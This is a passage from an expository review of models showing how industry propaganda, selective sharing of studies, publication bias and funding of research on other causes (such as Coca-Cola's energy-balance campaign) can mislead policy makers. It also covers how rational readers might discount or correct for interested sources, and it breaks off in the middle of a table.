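Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy, especially when the field is large and the problem is hard. It costs little, it can't produce an unwelcome result, and readers can't dismiss the studies as industry science. The example partly supports this conclusion. To subtract 3.2 per round with ten-patient studies, a company would have to run 20 of them, as many as the whole community runs, but with one-patient studies it would need only about 35 patients. Which strategy is stronger therefore depends on how small a study the company can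 get away with.

Independent scientists face a similar choice about how to divide their resources. Suppose a field can treat 100 patients per round. A policy maker who hears every result gains 2.0, however the scientists divide the patients. But a propagandist can extract only about −0.4 from two studies of 50, compared with −1.6 from ten studies of 10. Universities reward scientists for publishing often, which encourages small studies. Weatherall and colleagues suggest giving more credit for large studies, including those that find nothing, and concentrating grants on a few of them. Alternatively, scientists could pool their small studies before publishing, so that nobody can pick out the unlucky ones. Pooling seems safer where companies also select scientists by method. Concentrating grants on a few teams could leave a field with only a few methods, and a large study that uses a biased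 method is still biased.

### Journalists who report both sides

Journalists also choose which results the public hears about. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. In practice this meant giving each side roughly equal time, and historians have argued that the tobacco industry used the rule to get its preferred science on air.

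Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policy makers' only source. In each round, this journalist randomly picks one result that favours A and one that favours B. If a round produces no result for one side, the journalist repeats an earlier one. They compared this journalist with one who shares two results chosen at random and one who shares every result.

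Balanced reporting never improved the policy makers' beliefs, and at many settings it made them much less accurate. The beliefs still moved towards the truth, because results favouring the better option are a little stronger on average. With 20 scientists and the settings used above, the balanced pair adds about 0.1 to a reader's log-odds per round, two random results add 0.4, and the full set adds 4.0. To go from a credence of 0.25 to 0.99, a reader would need about 54 rounds of balanced pairs, 14 rounds of random pairs, or 2 rounds of the full set.

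Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a journalist who reports only surprising results. Some policy makers ended up believing the wrong theory, but the outcome depended so much on the size of the studies that they considered it ambiguous. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) uses a different model, in which events have numerical values, such as daily temperatures, and readers try to learn the average and the spread from journalists' reports. Reporting only extreme events distorted readers' beliefs even though every report was true. Balanced reporting also distorted their beliefs.

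Existing errors made these distortions worse. What counts as extreme, or as the middle ground between two sides, depends on what people already consider normal. If they are wrong about that, journalists will select especially misleading events. Mohseni and colleagues also modelled some readers as having confirmation bias, meaning they tended to accept evidence that fit their beliefs and reject evidence that didn't. Both practices could then split the public into opposing camps.

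The simulations support the recommendation that journalists report how many studies there are on each side, but not that they report only what most scientists believe. Nash, reviewing *The Misinformation Age*, a book by O'Connor and Weatherall that draws on the same models, objects that a scientific consensus can be badly wrong. Psychiatrists once agreed that homosexuality was a mental illness, and Nash asks why journalists should have given the dissenters only proportional coverage. The simulations can't settle this, because they measure the policy makers' beliefs only in runs where the scientists turned out to be right.

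### When negative results go unpublished

Results can also go missing without anyone trying to mislead. Researchers often don't write up studies that found no effect, and journals are reluctant to print them. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how this affects scientists' own beliefs.

In their model, researchers test a claim repeatedly. Journals publish every positive result (one that supports the claim) but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs on the published results by Bayes' rule, unaware that any are missing. Testing continues until the community is confident enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

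Suppose a test wrongly supports a false claim 5% of the time and misses a true one 20% of the time. A positive result then multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.80/0.05, or 16, which adds 2.8 to the log-odds. A negative result multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, which subtracts 1.6. A hundred tests of a false claim will produce about 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. If all of them are published, the log-odds fall by about 134, and a reader who started undecided rejects the claim. If all the positive results but only one negative result in 20 are published, the log-odds rise by about 6.5, and the same reader puts the odds at more than 600 to 1 in favour of the claim.

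When journals publish less than about 9% of negative results, each new publication on average makes readers more confident of the falsehood. Demanding stronger evidence therefore doesn't always help in the model, because waiting for more publications can make readers more certain of the error. With these error rates, stricter standards reduced the number of false facts only when journals published more than about 10% of negative results. With a false positive rate of 25%, stricter standards increased the number of false facts when journals published less than about 30% of negative results.

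Negative results can be published rarely enough to matter. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the FDA, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive. Only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative, and another 5 were published in a form that made them look positive. Practices that inflate false positives, such as trying many analyses and reporting the best one, further raise the required publication rate for negative results. If readers assume a false positive rate of 5% but the real one is 25%, the break-even point in the example rises from 9% to about 60%.

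True claims nearly always became accepted facts in this model because the missing results were the ones that counted against them. A company that denies a harm needs positive results to go missing instead. With the same error rates, 100 studies of a real harm would produce about 80 positive results and 20 negative ones. Readers would move towards denying the harm only if fewer than about 11 of the 80 positive studies were published. A company that controls most of the research on its product might be able to withhold enough of them, but one that funds a small share of the studies could not.

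Negative results may become easier to publish once a claim is widely believed, because they are then surprising. When Nissen and colleagues added this effect to their model, far fewer false claims became accepted as facts. They limit their conclusion to minor facts that a field considers settled after one or two dozen studies. They say the process they model would not apply to facts like the link between smoking and cancer, which rest on an enormous amount of research and have survived attacks by well-funded opponents.

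### A minority that ignores the evidence

*Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) is the more relevant model for claims of that size. It simulates the dispute over climate change using real global temperature records from 1950 to 2017. Scientists and contrarians number 1,000 between them, there are 1,000 members of the public, and everyone starts with a credence of 1% that the climate is changing.

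Each year, every scientist calculates the temperature trend over the last 15 years and multiplies the odds on climate change by 10 to the power of that trend. A trend of 0.02 degrees per year, for example, multiplies the odds by 1.05. The contrarians use only the last three years and subtract 0.015 from any trend before updating, so the same trend multiplies their odds by 1.01. The agents then exchange information five times before the next year's data arrive. The public sees no data and hears only the others' interpretations.

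Lewandowsky and colleagues first checked whether a focus on short periods was enough to keep someone unconvinced, and found that it was not. Agents who looked at only three years at a time changed their minds often but still came to accept climate change. Only the built-in bias allowed contrarians to resist for decades.

They then made 3%, 10% or 20% of the community contrarian, and varied the contrarians' share of all communications, up to half. The scientists reached the right conclusion every time, but in eight of the nine combinations they took longer than without contrarians. The exception was the case closest to the actual make-up of climate science, with 3% contrarians who spoke in proportion to their numbers.

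The public was more vulnerable. It eventually agreed with the scientists even when 20% of the community was contrarian, as long as contrarians got no more than their share of attention. It stayed unconvinced only when contrarians were heard far more often than their numbers warranted, perhaps as often as the scientists.

Lewandowsky and colleagues think this equal split best matches US opinion, since about 70% of Americans accepted that the planet was warming. That is weak support, because they inferred the amount of contrarian exposure largely from the opinion it was supposed to explain. The separate evidence on exposure is mixed. More than half of the coverage in leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002 balanced the two sides, but contrarians appeared in only 17% of media articles on climate change in 2011 and 2012. As Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge, the simulated public also accepted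 climate change far later than the American public did, and the model leaves out political attitudes and judgements about who is credible.

Unlike the propagandist, the contrarians misread the data as well as selecting from them, so selective sharing does not fully explain their success with the public.

### How much the simulations can establish

The policy makers in these simulations treat the propagandist's studies as a random sample, although a source that never reports a success for B should make them suspicious. Weatherall and colleagues accept that policy makers might do better if they compared each source's results with everyone else's, or allowed for filtering when they updated their beliefs. They leave both ideas to later work, and warn that some sensible-looking rules for handling unreliable sources can produce lasting polarization. A separate theory deals with how a fully rational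 reader would correct for selection.

In *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, Douven and Hegselmann (2021) use agents who get some information directly from the world and also average their opinions with those of others who roughly agree with them. Some of the agents lie. The rest have a possible defence, because they can adjust how close another agent's opinion must be to their own before they count it. The policy makers in the propagandist model have no such defence, so that model is best read as describing people who don't know that someone is filtering their evidence.

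Nash raises the different problem that many people who spread misleading science are sincere. Their sincerity affects how much blame they deserve, but it makes no difference to the simulation. A campaigner who honestly considers every study favouring B flawed, and so passes on only the others, has the same effect as the propagandist.

Researchers also disagree more generally about whether such simple simulations tell us anything about real science. On one view, they give "how-possibly" explanations, which show only that something could happen. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, argue that such explanations aren't worth much. They borrow the example of a joke model that leaves out liver disease, accidents and job loss, and is used to prove that people should drink alcohol all day. The model describes a possibility but doesn't help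 anybody understand drinking.

Before modellers draw conclusions about real science, Frey and Šešelja want them to check that a result holds when the numbers in the model change, and that it holds when more realistic assumptions replace the artificial ones. They applied the second check to the Zollman effect by having scientists either keep working on a theory until its rival had looked better for ten rounds in a row, or treat two theories as equally good if the gap between them was small. Either change removed the cycle's advantage over the complete network. In their view, models that pass such checks can serve as evidence about science and its history. Šešelja argues elsewhere that most simulations of scientific inquiry are theoretical abstractions used mainly for exploration, though we can still learn something about scientific rationality from them.

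Weatherall and colleagues reject the "how-possibly" label for their own work in favour of "how-potentially", the term Rosenstock and colleagues used, because historians have already documented the tobacco industry using both strategies. The simulation lets them compare outcomes with and without the propagandist while everything else stays the same, which they can't do with the archives.

Their model does well on the first of Frey and Šešelja's checks, which varies the parameters. The main trends held for communities of 4 to 50 scientists, studies of 1 to 1,000 trials and success rates from 51% to 70%. The second check, which varies the assumptions, has been less thorough. Removing double counting and changing which scientists the policy makers consulted made little difference to the results, but every version kept the policy makers' trust in the propagandist fixed, which is probably the most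 important assumption.

The central result does not depend much on simulation. A few lines of arithmetic show that a reader who takes a filtered sample for a random one can end up certain of a falsehood. It is much harder to say how far this happened with tobacco. Smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and the industry made large political contributions, so regulation might have been slow even without selective sharing. Weatherall and colleagues agree that modelling alone cannot show that the strategy delayed regulation. They base the claim that it did on the simulations and the historical record together.

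## Models in which accurate research on other causes misleads

A company can try to reduce blame for its product without selectively sharing studies of it, by funding or publicizing accurate research on other causes of the same harm. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses this strategy. Its main example is Coca-Cola, which funded research on exercise while other scientists were linking sugary drinks to weight gain and diabetes. Older cases include tobacco companies' research on asbestos and the sugar industry's work on dietary fat.

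O'Connor and Freeborn argue that this can mislead even a perfectly rational reader.

### How one cause explains away another

Their argument uses a causal network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of how probable each effect is given its causes. They introduce it with the example of sneezing. Pollen and colds both make people sneeze, and neither affects the other. Someone who starts sneezing should suspect both. If they then learn that the pollen count is high, they have less reason to think they have a cold, an effect called explaining away.

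The obesity example has the same structure. The two hypotheses are that sugary drinks lead to obesity and that inactivity does. Obesity levels rise with probability 0.1 if neither is true, 0.8 if only one is, and 0.9 if both are. A reader starts with a credence of 0.6 in the sugary drinks hypothesis and 0.4 in the inactivity hypothesis.

The reader then learns that obesity is rising. If drinks lead to obesity, the probability of a rise is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.84. If they don't, it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.38. The reader's odds that drinks lead to obesity therefore rise from 1.5:1 to about 3.3:1, a credence of 0.77.

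Next, the reader becomes certain that inactivity leads to obesity. The probability of a rise is now 0.9 if drinks also lead to obesity and 0.8 if they don't, so the rise is very weak evidence about drinks. The odds that drinks lead to obesity are 1.5 × 0.9/0.8, or about 1.7 to 1, and the reader's credence falls to 0.63. The last row of the table shows the result if inactivity had turned out to be harmless.

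| What the reader knows | Credence that drinks lead to obesity | Credence that inactivity does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Obesity is rising | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Obesity is rising and inactivity is a cause | 0.63 | 1 |
| Obesity is rising and inactivity is not a cause | 0.92 | 0 |

According to a note by O'Connor and Freeborn, one cause of a harm explains away another if and only if it raises the probability of the harm by a smaller factor when the other is present. Here inactivity multiplies the probability of a rise by 8 if drinks are harmless, but only by 1.125 if they aren't. If it instead tripled the probability in both cases, from 0.1 to 0.3 if drinks are harmless and from 0.3 to 0.9 if they aren't, learning about inactivity would not change the credence that drinks are harmful. So in this model, distraction fails for a product that multiplies the risk from other causes.

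### How much, rather than whether

Public disputes are often about how much a product contributes to a harm, and O'Connor and Freeborn adapt the example to this question. The reader thinks that people drink a lot of sugary drinks and that they are inactive, and is 80% sure of each. With the same table, the probability of a rise in obesity is 0.836. New research then persuades the reader that inactivity has a stronger effect, producing a rise with probability 0.9 by itself (up from 0.8) and 0.95 together with drinks (up from 0.9).

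If the reader keeps the overall probability at 0.836, the probability that drinks alone would produce a rise has to drop from 0.8 to 0.5.

This reader may not have made a mistake. The 0.5 is calculated from the other numbers, so if those are right, it is right too, and the reader had previously blamed drinks too much. If the true figure for drinks is still 0.8, the overall probability should have risen to 0.884, and the reader's mistake was to hold it fixed. Either way, accurate research on inactivity leads to a false belief only if another number is wrong.

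### Whether true findings leave the reader worse off

O'Connor and Freeborn anticipate the objection that accurate findings should give people an accurate picture. Their first example partly supports this objection, since the reader's credence that drinks lead to obesity rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.63. Even proof that a dozen other causes were at work would not push it below 0.60, because a rise in obesity can't be evidence against something that makes a rise more likely. By contrast, a propagandist who shares only unfavourable results can drive a reader's credence towards zero.

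Suppose that sugary drinks and inactivity both lead to obesity. The reader's credence about drinks has then moved away from the truth, from 0.77 to 0.63, and their credence about inactivity has moved towards it, from 0.52 to 1. If we measure error by squaring each credence's distance from the truth and adding the results, the total halves, from 0.28 to 0.14. The reader is more accurate overall but less accurate about drinks, the question that matters to Coca-Cola. A legislator with the same credences who would tax sugary drinks only if their credence about drinks was at least 0.7 would vote for the tax before hearing about inactivity and against it afterwards.

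So the example shows a reader blaming more causes, which is a much weaker result than showing a reader who believes something false. O'Connor and Freeborn offer three replies to the objection, some of which add more than others.

One reply is that companies pick causes the public has been neglecting. This matters because, from the reader's point of view, honest research on another cause should leave the credence in drinks unchanged on average. Before anyone studies inactivity, the reader thinks there is a 52% chance that it is a cause. If it turns out to be one, the reader's credence that drinks are a cause will fall to 0.63, and if it doesn't, that credence will rise to 0.92. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.77, which is the reader's current credence. A company can therefore expect to gain from honest research on inactivity only if it has a better idea than the public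 of what the research will find, or if it publicizes the findings only when they help.

Another reply is that the reader hears too much about the distraction and too little about the product, which can do more damage. Suppose a good study of sugary drinks would multiply the odds that they cause obesity by four. A reader who has accepted inactivity as a cause would go from 0.63 to 0.87 on seeing it, and one who had never heard about inactivity would go from 0.77 to 0.93. Missing the study leaves the first reader 24 percentage points lower, while knowing about inactivity leaves that reader only 6 points below the second once both have seen the study. But exercise research causes the larger loss only if it takes scientists, money or attention away from research on drinks. That is plausible, since people have limited time to read about obesity. The reader in the model has no such limit, so the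 model leaves out distraction in the ordinary sense.

False or exaggerated claims can mislead readers, and the press often overstates scientific results. But these cases don't help show that accurate research misleads, because a reader who believes an exaggerated headline has received inaccurate information.

### False remedies and real side effects

In one of two variants that O'Connor and Freeborn describe, the company promotes a remedy that would supposedly prevent its product from causing harm. For example, the sugar industry publicized research on a vaccine against tooth decay, and tobacco companies sold filtered cigarettes as healthier. In the model, a reader starts with a credence of 0.6 that sugar leads to tooth decay and 0.1 that an effective vaccine exists. Learning that decay is rising raises the first credence to 0.93, and coming to believe in the vaccine then lowers it to 0.75.

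People who trust a vaccine might more naturally expect less decay in future than doubt what caused it in the past, a reading O'Connor and Freeborn also mention. On either reading, the variant usually depends on a false claim, because a company with a working remedy would not need propaganda. Technologies that might work one day, such as capturing carbon from fossil fuels, are harder cases. O'Connor and Freeborn still count promoting them as distraction when companies advertise the benefits before anyone knows how large they will be.

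The other variant concerns a policy's side effects, and the claims it relies on can be true. Scientists have legitimate worries about how offshore wind turbines affect whales, and politicians with oil and gas backing have used those worries to argue against wind power. Suppose that wind power has a 0.8 chance of reducing the effects of global warming (worth 1) and a 0.5 chance of harming birds (worth −1), giving it an expected value of 0.3. If new evidence raises the chance of harming birds to 0.9, the expected value falls to −0.1, and the policy looks worse than doing nothing.

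This reader has no false beliefs about wind power but mistakenly values the alternative at zero. O'Connor and Freeborn cite evidence that fossil fuels harm birds much more seriously than wind power does. If staying with fossil fuels were certain to harm birds and did nothing about warming, its value on the same scale would be −1, and wind power would still be the better choice.

### Coca-Cola and the Global Energy Balance Network

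Coca-Cola promoted "energy balance", the idea that weight depends on whether people burn as many calories as they take in. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but the idea allows a company to talk about exercise instead of drinks. It also shifts responsibility from the product to the customer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes the same shift in research on online misinformation.

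Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, searched for papers published from 2008 to 2016 that acknowledged funding from Coca-Cola. They sorted the abstracts of 389 of these papers by topic, and more than half fell under energy balance, physical activity, diabetes or obesity. They conclude that most of the support went to physical activity and disregarded diet. The count doesn't fully support this conclusion, because studies of diabetes and obesity can also be about diet, and the paper doesn't compare these topics with those of research that Coca-Cola hadn't funded. The grants to individuals are clearer evidence. The exercise scientist Steven Blair, who published more Coca-Cola-funded papers than anyone else, received about $5.4 million to study energy balance, and Gregory Hand, a public health dean, led a project that received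 $851,000.

Blair and Hand became leaders of the Global Energy Balance Network, a nonprofit that Coca-Cola set up with $1.5 million. Its president was James Hill of the University of Colorado. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) analyses the company's proposal for the group, which a senior executive emailed to a few academics in July 2014. Under the proposal, the network would "change the conversation" about obesity, act as an "honest broker" and promote practices that were effective "in terms of both policy and profit". Coca-Cola helped choose the network's leaders and edited its mission statement, according to emails described in CBS News' *Emails reveal Coke's role in anti-obesity group*, although the network's website said the company had no input into its activities. Hill replied that Coca-Cola had advised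 on the network's structure but that everyone understood the company would otherwise be "hands off".

Coca-Cola's contracts for individual studies gave it some power over results. For *Always read the small print* (2019), Steele, Ruskin and colleagues obtained five of its research agreements with North American universities. Several let Coca-Cola comment on papers before publication, though researchers could generally reject the comments. Some let it end a study without giving a reason. Steele and colleagues point out that a company could use such a clause to stop a study that was going badly for it, but they found no evidence that Coca-Cola had done so. Coca-Cola told The BMJ (2019) that it had no right to prevent publication and did not make funding depend on results.

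The strategy would work even if both statements were true, because distraction requires influence over topics but not over findings. There is some evidence that Coca-Cola had this influence. In 2012 it told its sponsored researchers that it had no role in what invited experts chose to talk about at an international congress on physical activity. But emails analysed in *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* show that an executive helped choose the topics that sponsored researchers would present there, and did so again in 2014. O'Connor and Freeborn add that many of the researchers whose careers the company promoted already favoured the energy balance message, so this was also industrial selection.

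However, the campaign did not rely only on accurate research. In a video announcing the network, Blair denied that overeating, fast food and sugary drinks were to blame for obesity, saying there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that they were. Fortune (2015) reports that Blair took the video down and retreated from the statement. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, the network also cited company-funded studies as "strong evidence" that people could prevent weight gain by staying active and eating more calories.

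By the end of November 2015, after a *New York Times* investigation, Coca-Cola had cut its ties with the network, the University of Colorado had said it would return $1 million, and the network had closed. These documents are good evidence of what the company intended, but they don't show whether the public came to blame sugary drinks any less. Experiments support the general idea that this can happen. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), an economic model of a sender who chooses which variables to reveal, cites two studies in which being given a causal story changed people's beliefs.

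### Whether the funder's motive matters

O'Connor and Freeborn say that research on other causes tends to harm public belief when companies fund and communicate it "cynically". Freeborn grants in an interview that tobacco money improved our understanding of asbestos, but calls the funding "outright deceit" because the companies knew that smoking was dangerous (Northeastern Global News, *Big business uses factual research to mislead the public, Northeastern study finds*).

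The funder's motive makes no difference in the model. The reader's credence that drinks are a cause falls to 0.63 whether the news about inactivity comes from Coca-Cola or from a charity that wants people to exercise. O'Connor and Freeborn accept that scientists' values, journalists' habits and social media algorithms can distort people's picture of causes in the same way without anyone intending it. The effects of self-interested funding can also partly cancel out. While the sugar industry was paying for research on fat, egg and dairy groups were paying for research on sugar. Freeborn thinks the result was confusion, though a reader as patient as the one in the model would have learned something about both.

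Motive helps predict which research will be missing. A company that promotes exercise to protect its sales of sugary drinks has a reason to stay quiet about those drinks, while a charity that promotes exercise for its own sake does not. O'Connor and Freeborn suggest a rule under which Coca-Cola could publicize research on inactivity only if it also told people about the link between soda and diabetes. The rule would not require anyone to prove a motive.

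## Whether a rational reader should discount evidence from an interested source

The policy makers in the propagandist model treat a filtered set of studies as a random sample, which causes most of the harm. A reader who knows that someone with a stake in the answer paid for or chose the evidence should be able to do better, but people disagree about how. Some think the reader should ignore who paid and judge the study itself, while others would give the study less weight. Statisticians and economists tend to ask instead how the evidence reached the reader and what other evidence existed.

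### Judging the study and not the payer

Conrad and Becker (2010), in *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies*, propose ten criteria for deciding whether to believe a study, whoever funded it. For example, the lead scientist should have a legal right to publish without the sponsor's approval, and outsiders should be able to see the data. Scientists must also disclose their funding, but industry money does not count against a study. It only prompts the reader to apply the other criteria. (Becker works for the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, so the article itself comes from an interested source.)

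The case against dismissing industry studies is partly practical. Companies carry out most of the safety research on chemicals, often because the law requires it, so a regulator who dismissed their studies would have little evidence left. The case is also partly about fairness. Conrad and Becker (2011), replying to critics in *Chemical Safety Studies*, point out that someone always pays for research, and that governments and environmental groups can influence results too.

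If a reader could see exactly how scientists ran and reported a study, the funder's name would add nothing. The name is useful only as a clue to what the reader can't see. Good methods leave less hidden, and some began as a way for opponents to settle a dispute without having to trust each other. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) gives the example of Jan Baptiste van Helmont, a 17th-century physician who challenged his rivals over bloodletting. He proposed dividing 200 or 500 poor patients between the two sides by lot, counting the funerals and paying the winner 300 florins. Drawing lots would have prevented either side from picking the healthier patients.

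Readers rarely have all the relevant information. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* (2014) concludes that assessing research without considering its funding is likely to be ineffective or impractical in many cases. Most of the ten criteria it discusses concern precautions against bias, and a study can meet them and still be biased. Conrad and Becker reply that routine toxicity tests follow public guidelines and have independent quality checks, which leaves less room for a sponsor's influence. But according to *Standardized Study Designs, Value Judgments, and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2016), scientists make many choices about method that no standard protocol can settle.

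The more basic problem is that biased production and selective sharing work through studies the reader doesn't have, so the reader can't apply any of the ten criteria to those studies.

### Giving interested work less weight

Sutton, Woodruff and colleagues (2011), in *Conrad and Becker's "10 Criteria" Fall Short of Addressing Conflicts of Interest*, would keep industry studies in the evidence but treat the funding as a possible source of bias. They argue that the link between sponsorship and favourable results is well documented in clinical research, and that nobody has shown a credibility score removes it. Conrad and Becker accept that the link exists for drug trials but doubt it extends to toxicology.

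Discounting evidence from an interested source is like discounting readings from an instrument with a poor record. If thermometers from one factory often read high, it is reasonable to trust a new one from that factory less, even if nothing looks wrong with it.

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and members of the US public about economics papers. On average, trust in a finding fell by 28% when people learned that an author had a conflict of interest. Barrios and colleagues argue that this figure understates the discount, because readers already suspect that some authors have conflicts and have lowered their trust in advance. After correcting for this, they estimate that a paper with a conflict has 39% less power to change a reader's mind than an identical paper without one.

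The discount varies widely with the type of interest. In the same survey, it was 58% when a company supplied the data and kept a right to review the paper, but 13% when the author only had a record of publishing similar findings. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* likewise argues that some funding conditions put research at much more serious risk than others, so a reader should not suspect all interested research equally.

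Discounting by payer also does nothing about selective sharing, because the studies come from independent scientists.

### Counting the missing studies

Discounting evidence has a limit even when the reader discounts the right studies, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a treatment works either 55% or 45% of the time, and a reader starts undecided. A funder who wants people to believe the lower rate shows the reader five studies of ten patients each, with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 successes.

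Together the studies have 14 more failures than successes. Each extra failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.55/0.45, so a reader who takes the studies at face value reaches odds of (0.55/0.45)¹⁴, or about 17 to 1.

Now suppose the reader knows that the funder ran 20 studies and shows only those with fewer than five successes, so the other 15 each had at least five. A study has a 73.8% chance of at least five successes if the true rate is 55%, and a 49.6% chance if it is 45%. Each missing study therefore multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.738/0.496, or about 1.49, and all 15 multiply them by about 395. The visible studies favour the lower rate by about 17 to 1, so the 20 studies together favour the higher rate by about 24 to 1.

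| How the reader treats the five studies | Resulting odds | Credence in the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| At face value | 17 to 1 for the lower rate | 0.06 |
| With 39% less weight | 5.5 to 1 for the lower rate | 0.15 |
| Ignores them | Even | 0.50 |
| Allows for the 15 missing studies | 24 to 1 for the higher rate | 0.96 |

(The second row applies the 39% to the log-odds, which is only a rough translation of the survey's measure.)

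Discounting the five studies can at most reduce their effect to nothing, so it can't turn them into evidence for the other side. The discounting readers end up closer to each other than to a reader who allows for the missing studies. That reader counts all five visible studies in full, as genuine results out of 20, and so isn't being especially hostile to the funder.

However, the reader has to know how many studies the funder ran. If there were only 10, the odds would still favour the lower rate by about 2.3 to 1, and at 12 they would be almost even. A reader who thought that 5, 10 and 20 studies were equally likely would end up with odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate, which is too weak to support much of a conclusion. The need to know the number of studies is the main argument for registering trials before they start.

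The reader also has to know why studies are missing. If 15 studies never finished because a laboratory flooded, their absence is not evidence about the rate, and the correct odds are 17 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. Wrongly suspecting an honest funder can therefore be as bad a mistake as trusting a dishonest one.

### When silence gives the game away

If readers can reason like this, hiding evidence may not work. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that it often fails because the audience takes silence as bad news.

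To illustrate the argument with the same funder, suppose everyone knows that there are 20 studies and that the funder can hide results but not falsify them. Readers also know that it hides every study with five or more successes, so each hidden study multiplies their odds on the higher rate by 1.49. A published study with exactly five successes would leave the odds unchanged, so the funder does better to publish those studies. Readers then infer that every study still hidden had at least six successes, so the funder does better to publish those with exactly six, and so on.

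| Funder hides studies with at least | Each hidden study multiplies the odds on the higher rate by | Publishing one with exactly that many would multiply them by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.93 | 1.49 |
| 7 | 2.61 | 2.23 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 3.33 |
| 9 | 5.17 | 4.98 |
| 10 | 7.44 | 7.44 |

At every step except the last, the funder does better by publishing its least damaging hidden study. In the end it hides only studies with perfect scores, if any, so readers know exactly what a hidden study found. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it worked reliably, nobody would need to force companies to publish.

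Unravelling depends on readers knowing what evidence the source has. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it can stop early when they don't, because a source with bad news can pass for one with no news. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has run a single ten-patient study, and readers hear nothing. If the company would have hidden any result of six or more successes, its silence multiplies the odds on the higher rate by only about 1.2. Publishing six successes would multiply them by 1.49, so the company hides that result. It would publish five successes, which leave the odds unchanged, so unravelling stops there. Even if the study had ten successes out of ten, silence would multiply the odds by only about 1.2, whereas publishing would multiply them by 7.4.

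Dye's case seems much closer to ordinary corporate research, where outsiders rarely know which studies exist. Unravelling also assumes that readers draw the right inference from silence, and experiments can test whether real people do.

### Choosing the test, the place and the patients

A source can also persuade a rational audience without hiding anything. In a 2011 theory of persuasion by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, the source openly chooses which test to run and must reveal the result. Their example is a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers apply to a company and a regulator.

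Suppose that 30 out of 100 products are safe, and the regulator approves a product only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. A perfect test would lead to 30 approvals. The company instead picks a test that passes every safe product and also 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A product that passes is 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves all 60 that pass, half of them unsafe.

The regulator in this example understands the test and reasons correctly, so it has already allowed for the test's weakness and has nothing left to discount. Refusing to look at the results would help only if it pushed the company into running a better test. Conrad and Becker report the complaint that industry-supported chemical studies use methods or strains of animal that tend to miss harm. The theory suggests that the remedy is to control the choice of test, because scepticism about the results cannot change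 which test was run.

Real researchers also make choices that readers can't observe. Di Tillio and colleagues ask what happens when a researcher who always wants approval makes these choices strategically and the evaluator adjusts for it.

In their model, a treatment may work in Milan, in Copenhagen, in both or in neither, with a chance of one half in each city. A patient scores one point for being healthy anyway, which half of patients are, and another point if the treatment works. The evaluator sees one treated patient's score and estimates the average effect across the two cities. The researcher can cheat in any of three ways:

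- learn privately whether the treatment works in one city, and run the study there only if it does
- learn privately whether one patient is healthy anyway, and treat that patient only if so
- run a study in each city and report the better one

| Researcher's behaviour | Estimate after a score of 0 | After 1 | After 2 | Chance of a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Picks the city | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 38% |
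| Picks the patient | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 38% |
| Reports the better study | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 44% |

A demanding evaluator might approve only if the estimate is at least 0.7. With an honest researcher, a score of 2 is enough. If the researcher can pick the city, no score is enough, so the evaluator never approves and both of them lose. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis. The researcher would like to promise not to pick, but would gain by breaking the promise once the evaluator believed it.

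Picking a healthy patient has the opposite effect on this evaluator and helps them. A healthy patient scores 2 whenever the treatment works, while a sick one scores 1, the same as a healthy patient given a useless treatment. Choosing healthy patients removes some of this ambiguity. A score of 2 still proves that the treatment works in that city, and it now turns up more often.

The two results reverse when the evaluator is undemanding and approves unless the estimate falls below about 0.3. Letting the researcher pick the city now helps the evaluator, because a score of 0 from a researcher who looked for a good city shows that the treatment works in neither city. Letting the researcher pick the patient hurts the evaluator, because a score of 1 becomes weaker evidence. Adding an untreated patient for comparison would completely remove that harm at these settings.

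So a rational reader should not assume that every kind of manipulation makes evidence worse. But Di Tillio and colleagues' model has one treated patient and two possible effects, and they describe its results as illustrative. In practice, the reader would also need to know which kind of manipulation had occurred. They cite a documented counterpart to at least one kind, in 111 trials of an energy-saving programme run by a company with local utilities, where the early sites showed larger savings than the later ones.

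### Evidence against a source's own interest

If a source leans towards favourable reports, an unfavourable one ought to be more convincing than usual. *On the Assessed Strength of Agents' Bias* (Landes and Osimani, 2020) builds this into a Bayesian model in which a biased source is more likely than a reliable one to report what its sponsor wants, but sometimes reports the opposite.

Suppose a reliable scientist declares a safe product safe 90% of the time and a harmful one safe 20% of the time. For a biased scientist, the figures are 99% and 70%.

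| Report | Reliable scientist | Biased scientist |
|---|---|---|
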